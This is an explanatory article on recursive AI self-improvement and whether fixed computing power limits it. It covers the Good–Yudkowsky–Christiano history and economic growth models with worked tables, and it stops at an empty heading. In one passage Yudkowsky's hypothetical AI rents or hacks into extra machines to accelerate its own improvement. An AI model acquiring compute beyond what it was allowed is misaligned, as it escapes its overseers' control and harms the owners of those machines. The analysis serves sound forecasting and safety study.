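# AI Self-Improvement from Human to Superhuman Level, and Whether Computing Power Limits It

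## The claim, its history and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over the strong claim that an AI about as good at AI research as human researchers could soon become far better than any of them, mainly by improving its own algorithms, and even sooner with more computing power. Computing power, or compute, is measured either in arithmetic operations or in the chips that perform them. The main dispute is whether better algorithms could take the process a long way on the chips a developer already has, or whether it would stall until someone builds more.

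Part of the self-improvement loop already exists. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes companies whose AI agents (systems that do long tasks on their own) write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. AISI reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention, but other writers use it much more loosely.

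Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the usage so inconsistent that they instead built their analysis on self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. A company could automate all its research and still not achieve this if each new idea were harder to find than the last. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better algorithms and data alone, with a fixed stock of chips.

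### The claim in steps

1. An AI system matches skilled human researchers at the work of improving AI.
2. Its developer sets it to improve the algorithms that it runs on itself.
3. The improved system does the next round of research better than the first system did, and so on through later rounds.
4. Extra compute speeds up every round.

The claim depends mostly on the third step, which requires the gains to outpace the growing difficulty of finding more. If the first round makes the system 10 percent better at research, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent and so on, the system levels off at roughly a fifth better than it started, and the claim fails even though every round produced a better system. Rounds also take time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that training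 a new leading model takes about three months and that adjusting an existing one takes much less time.

### The algorithms to be improved

Learning algorithms turn data into a trained model. The standard example is gradient descent. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training it predicts the next word of a text, and a formula scores how wrong the prediction was. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and the program moves every weight a little that way:

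new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

leerob, in *Understanding AI*, likens training to a loop that runs many times and adjusts the weights slightly on each pass. A better learning algorithm might reach the same error in half the passes.

Inference algorithms determine how a trained model arrives at an answer. A model asked for 17 times 24 can guess immediately, or it can first write out that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then add them. The weights are the same in both cases, but writing out the steps uses more compute and leads to fewer errors. OpenAI's o3 model reasoned at length in this way, and Forethought counts such methods as software progress. They blur the line between software and compute, because copying a method requires no extra chips, but each use of it takes chip time.

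Planning algorithms choose a course of action by looking ahead. In tree search, a chess program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those. It then scores the positions at the end and works back to the best first move. With 30 options a turn, looking four turns ahead means 810,000 positions, and looking five turns ahead means 24.3 million. The plain version of the algorithm therefore needs thirty times the compute to look one turn further. A version that skips unpromising branches can look much further ahead on the same chips. The benefit of compute depends heavily on the algorithm that uses it, which complicates nearly every argument about the fourth step of the claim.

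### What compute can buy

Training compute is the amount of computation used in the run that produces a model. A developer with spare chips can use them for a larger run, with a bigger model, more data or both, and this has generally produced a more capable system.

The same chips could also be used for trial runs that test research ideas, and compute used this way is called experimental compute. Someone who thinks of a change to gradient descent has to train models with and without the change and compare them. The comparison may take a week even if the idea took an hour, and a cleverer researcher does not make a given trial run finish sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories often use a large part of their compute for such work.

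Inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model, can provide research labour by running more copies of an AI researcher. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. But the copies all have the same training, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that a self-improving system needs variety in its inputs and that many instances of one model tend to converge on the same tasks. A hundred thousand copies may therefore contribute much less than a hundred thousand different researchers would.

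A developer can also let each copy think for longer before it answers, or make each copy think faster. Spreading one model over more chips and handling fewer requests at a time produces each word sooner, but uses more chip time per word. This works only until communication between the chips limits the speed. Speed matters most when each step of reasoning depends on the last, because extra copies can't help with such work. All these uses compete for the same chips, which are also needed to run the researchers' experiments.

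### Measuring progress

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. As a simple illustration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

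Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A passage on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, written in the voice of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example. Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute to train, and researchers find a fourfold "compute multiplier". They can now train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would have needed 400 before. The speaker adds that such multipliers stack, and expects Anthropic's Claude models to find them without human help, faster and faster. This forecast is the central claim of the debate. The arithmetic also holds only if a multiplier found on a small training run applies to a large one, which is not true of every algorithm.

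Effective compute measures the inputs to a model, so researchers need a separate measure of the model's capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a single score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI uses many models' results on many benchmarks to statistically estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two models can be compared even if they have not been tested on the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as capable.

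METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people, who do the tasks first. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may take only ten minutes. Cunningham and colleagues consider both measures flawed. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy. For example, an AI could become superhuman at tuning training runs but remain ordinary at many other tasks.

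### From Good to Christiano

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines, once started, to soon outstrip human powers, and to a 1959 piece by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good gave the classic statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, the machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, summarizes the idea as each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn.

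Good's paper also contains an early version of the argument about resources. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody should bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support the doubling. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is also too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine can be able to design better machines without causing an explosion, if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

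Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, took up the missing part of the argument in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky imagined someone asking an AI to improve an algorithm for storing and retrieving memories that the AI's own memory also uses. The AI could then install the improved algorithm in itself. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest from a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, the total grows linearly (*y* = *mt*), but if the investor uses it to buy more bonds, the growth compounds (d*y*/d*t* = *my*).

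Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", with only a narrow range of cases in between. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron sets off 0.9994 others and runs away if each sets off 1.0006. His examples of flatlining were an optimising compiler, which gets faster once when it rewrites its own code and never again, and Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules of thumb and stalled after a few useful changes.

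More compute could move a system across the threshold. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then rents or hacks into many more machines. Even if ten thousand times the compute made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement to its code would run on all the new hardware. Whether the returns are that poor depends on the algorithm. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, searched the raw tree of moves, while Kasparov relied on the regularities of the game. Yudkowsky thought it natural that exponentially more search would bring only steady gains in playing strength. He expected better returns from cleverer systems, and cited the human brain, which is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size.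 He rightly called such biological analogies "fraught", because they concern progress up to human intelligence and are of little help in predicting progress beyond it.

Hanson replied that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that a small group improving its own tools cannot supply them all. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a skilled team that built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team was years ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson added that the ability to rewrite oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it well. Engelbart's team is a weaker precedent than it seems, because its tools never changed the brains of the people using them, while Yudkowsky's AI would change its own. The point about small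 insights does not depend on Engelbart, though, and an AI that has to find thousands of them may need thousands of experiments.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom condensed the argument into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the optimisation power applied to it (the amount of skilled design effort) divided by its "recalcitrance" (its resistance to improvement). As the system takes over its own design, optimisation power grows with its intelligence, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. The formula alone can't settle whether this will happen, but it helps identify what evidence is needed. Bostrom also developed the idea of a hardware overhang, a phrase Yudkowsky had already used in 2008. If software is the last missing piece, there will already be enough chips to run many copies of the new system at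 high speed when someone develops it.

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued against a sudden threshold. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and that one will already speed up progress. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside historical experience. The partial automation that AISI describes in 2026 looks like the intermediate stage Christiano expected, though how fast later progress will be remains open.

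### Three current answers

Some hold that AI could improve itself to superhuman level through software alone. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that a self-improving AI, past a certain point, would improve until it neared the limits of the hardware it already had. Forethought is more cautious and gives about a 50 percent chance that AI improving its own software can sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

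Others expect computing power to limit AI self-improvement. They argue that if research needs both thinking and experiments, and neither can replace the other, then many AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a serious possibility, citing work by Parker Whitfill with Cheryl Wu and with Anson Ho, and note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in computing power. Self-improvement might still continue despite a chip shortage. Forethought describes two further loops, in which AI designs better chips and then, with robots, builds more of them. But fitting new chip designs into existing factories takes months and building new factories takes years, so acceleration that depended on these steps would be much less abrupt.

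The third answer is that something other than chips runs short first, most often human judgement. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one system. Lambert also thinks coordination costs grow, so that the more agents work on a problem, the more of their effort is lost or repeated. He was writing in March 2026. By November, AISI could point to projects in which AI systems proposed and tested their own ideas, so agents can now take on broader work than improving a single test score.

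Salvaggio's version concerns how anyone can tell that a change is an improvement. Computers can check code and mathematics automatically, and training against such checks has made models much better at both. They can't check the choice of a research question this way, so Salvaggio doubts that AI can carry out the whole cycle of improving itself, even granting METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio cites as an opponent, predicted in the same month that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

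Cunningham and colleagues also list a lack of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, but they cite a 2024 finding by Ho and others that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data. If that continues, a lack of data should not stop the process.

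## Growth models: when self-improvement speeds up on a fixed stock of chips

A self-improving AI's progress speeds up only if its improvements outpace the growing difficulty of finding more. Economists first modelled that difficulty to explain why the number of researchers has to keep growing just to hold economic growth steady. Applied to AI, their models give a threshold above which progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips and below which it slows.

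Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that requires eighteen, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the three doublings require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the previous one.

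### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for research of this kind, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, which could be the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the scale and does not affect whether progress accelerates.

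The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.74, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, a given team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year, while if β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount. In the second case, a team that takes efficiency from 1 to 2 in its first year would take it from 10 to 11 in its tenth, a gain of only 10 percent.

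Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δR^λ/A^β. If β is above zero, this rate falls as efficiency rises for a research team of fixed size. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For the growth rate to stay steady, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. The return to research, r, is the ratio λ/β. With steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Analysts can estimate r from human research, before AI takes over the work. Some of their estimates for past software are below 1 and others are above it.

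### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Now suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency: R = cA, where c depends on the fixed stock of chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ c^λ A^(1+λ−β)

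and a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and if λ is smaller, it falls. Progress therefore accelerates only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Epoch AI gives this condition, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it too. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

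The table shows what this means if β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings together (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 21 months | 121 months |
| 1 | 1.00 times | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 35 months |

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. For example, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2 give an r of 2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, the same as in the bottom row. The bottom row requires a λ of 1.2, which would mean that researchers working in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is still 1.2, and each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before.

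The top row is a counterexample to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Each generation designs a better one without human help, but each improvement takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion.

Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI should either flatline or blow up holds up better, but only partly. His reinvested bond is the case r = 1, which is indeed a knife-edge. Below that threshold, though, progress doesn't flatten out. In the top row, efficiency grows roughly as the fifth power of time and still rises a thousandfold in ten years. In a faster example from Forethought, with λ = 1, r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing further. For AI to become far better than human researchers, the total gain must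 be large, and a slowing process could produce such a gain if it starts fast enough.

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation eventually predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is 46 months in the bottom row. Chan and colleagues point out that this cannot happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips can only run so fast. At some point r must fall below 1. They add that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates considered here. The equation is a reasonable guide to whether progress would accelerate at the start, but not to how far it would go.

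The step from A to R also depends on what A measures. It works neatly if A is the efficiency of running a model, because a model that needs half as much compute to run yields twice as many researchers. Most estimates of r, however, come from training efficiency. A better training method produces a more capable model, not more copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that capability and the equivalent number of researchers rise in proportion, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". It could easily underestimate the value of capability, since many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one. On the other hand, Epoch AI notes that the equation has thinking as the only input to research, so it overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on experiments that software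 cannot make much more efficient.

### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues wanted a condition that also applies when AI does only part of the research, and that companies could check with their own data. They built it from elasticities, which measure the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 percent. When one quantity affects another through several steps, the elasticities multiply. For example, if 1 percent more efficiency raises a model's capability by 2 percent, and each percent of capability speeds up research by 0.3 percent, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If any step weakens towards zero, for instance because the AI researchers are all waiting for something else, the whole loop weakens too.

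Efficiency also affects its own growth directly, because ideas get harder to find. After combining the two effects and rearranging, Cunningham and colleagues arrive at this condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is Jones's r. In the fully automated case above, research effort rises one for one with efficiency, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

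To quantify the condition, they set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the models in Epoch AI's data, the score rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They have almost no evidence of how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong the response would have to be to meet the condition. It would take about 15 percent more research productivity per ECI point. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is what the next doubling of efficiency requires when r is 1.

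Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

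Even the 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, and because human labour is only one input to research, a fourfold gain for engineers means a smaller gain for the laboratory. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so the latest point may be worth much more than the first. Chan and colleagues, who cite this calibration, judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

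The threshold is just as uncertain. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than a tripling each year, and Cunningham and colleagues list one that is tenfold. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7 percent. That is below their estimate of the current figure, so this one plausible change would reverse their result. But research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown much faster than efficiency, r is lower and the threshold is higher. In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

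A further assumption is that efficiency and training compute are interchangeable, so that doubling either has the same effect on capability. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could fail with an extreme alternative, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further rise in A does nothing until the developer gets more compute. Algorithms that help only in large training runs would behave somewhat like this. But they argue that researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing, and that an AI limited to a fixed stock of chips would look for methods suited to smaller runs. Because compute kept growing in the past, the historical trend alone cannot show which account is right.

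The calibration also omits a loop that would support the claim. Better algorithms can make a trained model more capable and also reduce the compute it needs to run, so the same chips can produce more research. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the main one and find that the two together can cross the threshold when the main loop alone does not. They think the extra loop is currently weak because, in one test, AI agents given more inference compute soon stopped finding improvements.

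### Narrow progress and growth spurts

An acceleration in algorithmic progress need not spread to everything else AI does. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop runs only through the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. Broad capabilities benefit from better algorithms but don't help improve them.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each gain in efficiency improves them, and on whether that effect shrinks over time. If efficiency grows twice as fast this year as last year, but each percent gain adds only half as much to broad capability, then broad capability improves at the same speed as last year. Cunningham and colleagues think a lack of data could have this effect in practical fields, while optimisation, coding and much of mathematics advance quickly because computers can check the results. The division would be less clean in practice than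 in the model, because an AI that was good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

Acceleration can also be real but temporary, and Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. For example, a training process might have two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute, with AI able to improve only the first. As the first step's compute use falls from 50 to 25 to 12.5 units, the total falls from 100 to 75 to 62.5. The total can never fall below 50, so the whole process can't become more than twice as efficient, however much the first step improves. A hard ceiling has a similar effect. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed.

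They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. So a few months of accelerating progress inside a company would be weak evidence of a lasting explosion. The evidence would be stronger if the gains came from several parts of the process, including those where tests take a long time.

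### More tasks and cheaper tasks

Jones's R represents research effort as a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Neither automation nor better measurement removes this flaw. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Jones's equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks, all of which people can do and some of which AI can do.

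In this model, capability means the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means how much work one unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. Doing a lot of one task only partly makes up for doing little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Tadepalli sets to 0.61, measures how well tasks can replace each other. When σ is near 0, research needs all the tasks in nearly fixed proportions, and when σ is above 1, the tasks replace each other well.

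Suppose AI's efficiency improves without limit but its capability stays fixed, so it can do only half the tasks. The human staff would all move to the other half, and each of those tasks would get twice as many people. Research output could then grow at most twofold if σ is 0, and at most about sixfold if σ is 0.61. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the part of a process that doesn't improve limits how fast the whole can go.

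If capability improves but efficiency does not, a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more can never have more than 2,000 researchers' worth of effort. Each new task its AI learns spreads the same chips more thinly. With effort capped, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Making AI run on less computing power adds research effort, as population growth does in an economy that depends on human researchers.

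Lasting acceleration therefore requires both, and Tadepalli derives a return for each:

efficiency return = λη/β > 1

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

When the level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The parameters λ and β have the same meaning as in Jones's equation. The lower of the two returns determines long-run progress.

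Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. At that return, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the threshold of 2.

Estimating the capability return takes more steps because no one has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and none that are longer. The horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. He uses human completion times on METR's tasks to estimate how research hours are split between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work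 that previously only people could do. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

To allow for error, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. In 56 percent of the draws the efficiency return exceeded 1. The capability return did so in 85 percent, and both did in 49 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose to span the evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different one. The evidence also comes from years in which compute and staff were growing.

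He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the draws. But both estimates are fragile. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four sources, which individually give returns from 0.1 to 1.36. The capability figure depends on the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the return from 3.45 to about 1.4, as does setting σ to 0. Doing both lowers it to about 0.5, which would make capability the obstacle.

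Tadepalli's return of 1.07 and Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 percent, which is below the 15 percent threshold, can both be right. The 9 percent measures how much recent models have helped research so far, while they could do only part of it. Tadepalli's returns describe where progress would head in the long run if past rates of improvement continued. An AI could fall short of the threshold today and pass it later, as it takes on more of the research.

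The task model only partly fixes the flaw that prompted it. It counts better work on a task that AI can already do as higher efficiency, so within each task, many cheap, adequate attempts are still as good as one brilliant one. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research, which other forecasters consider central. The model also never reaches full automation, because people always do some share of the tasks. If AI could do every task, the capability condition would drop out, leaving the efficiency condition, which is Jones's r > 1 with efficiency measured by running costs.

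The largest omission in Tadepalli's model is the compute needed for experiments. Chips in the model only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for an experiment to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to test two versions of a model in which research needs both labour and compute. The two versions gave divergent results, so the data did not settle how much the omission matters.

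## Growth models: how a fixed stock of chips could cap research speed

At Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett developed the objection that AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments. An early version of it appeared in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which argued that if compute limits AI progress more than talent does, an AI that starts with few resources is much less likely to quickly pull ahead of the rest of the world.

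Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* explains the mechanism most clearly. Research needs both thinking and experimental data, and more of one only partly makes up for less of the other. AI researchers could therefore speed up progress for a while, but eventually the developer would need more chips for experiments, and somebody would have to make them.

The evidence is indirect. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. In an earlier study of software research, Epoch AI suggested that better hardware speeds progress by letting researchers explore more complex algorithms. But the number of researchers also grew quickly in those years, so the similar growth rates don't show whether people could have made the same progress with fewer experiments.

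Epoch AI adds that software libraries, laboratory equipment and coding assistants have already automated much of research without causing an explosion. It made this point before AI agents did much research, and before METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled.

Many AI researchers also expect compute to be a constraint. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some interviewees thought engineers could overcome the compute limit by scaling up, while others saw a possible physical barrier to explosive growth.

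### The production function

For a number, Epoch AI turned to factories. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI argues that a value this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reconstructs the argument with a production function that economists use for inputs that partly replace each other:

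Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The equation leaves aside for now that ideas get harder to find. Davidson sets the weight α to 0.5, which means that 1 percent more compute would speed up progress today by 0.5 percent. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). A ρ of −0.4 gives a σ of about 0.71, close to the manufacturing figure.

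With compute fixed at 1, the function becomes

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

With ten times the labour, L^(−0.4) is about 0.4, the bracket is about 0.7, and progress is 2.4 times as fast as today. As the number of AI researchers grows without limit, L^(−0.4) shrinks to zero and the bracket falls to 0.5. The speed therefore approaches an upper limit of 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's.

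The cap depends heavily on ρ. The table gives the speed of progress as a multiple of today's, assuming equal weights and no added chips.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no cap |

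With ten times the labour, the rows are still close together, so a laboratory that measured the effect of a modest increase in labour could not easily tell a cap of 6 from a cap of 1,000. The general formula for the cap is α^(1/ρ), so the cap also depends on the weight α. With ρ at −0.4, an α of 0.3 would raise the cap to about 20 and an α of 0.7 would lower it to 2.4.

A cap also changes the condition for acceleration, which was r > 1 when thinking was the only input. Once research effort reaches a cap, the growth rate of efficiency is δ × cap^λ / A^β, which falls as A rises for any β above zero, however high r is.

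Davidson could not tell how Epoch AI arrived at a gain of less than tenfold, but a simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose λ and β are both 1, efficiency is tripling every year, and unlimited AI labour arrives tomorrow, with research speed capped at 5.7 times its current level. Efficiency would rise about sevenfold in the first year, but by the end of the second it would be only about 13 times its starting level. Within three years it would be lower than if the tripling had continued, with staff and chips growing as before.

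### What more chips would add

The function treats compute and labour alike, so ten times the compute with the same human staff also makes progress 2.4 times as fast. The staff could not design and interpret enough experiments to use all the new chips well. If compute and labour both increase tenfold, progress is ten times as fast.

When labour is unlimited, the speed is K × 5.7, so ten times the compute raises the cap from 5.7 to about 57. Doubling a developer's experimental compute would speed up its research by about 38 percent today, but would double the speed if it had unlimited AI researchers. The compute bottleneck therefore counts against self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips, but it strengthens the claim that extra compute would speed it up.

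Steady growth in chips would still not make progress accelerate indefinitely. Suppose staff and experimental compute have both been tripling every year, and unlimited AI labour then arrives while chips keep tripling. With λ and β at 1, efficiency would rise to 5.7 times its old trend and then go back to tripling every year. The developer would be about 19 months ahead of that trend, and the lead would stop growing.

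The function leaves out the chips that AI labour uses. A developer that moved half its experimental compute to running AI researchers would halve the cap, from 5.7 to about 2.8. Developers already face this choice. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models rose a hundredfold in six months, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite. The share must therefore have been at most 1 percent at the start of that period, and it cannot rise a hundredfold again.

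### Could better research avoid the cap?

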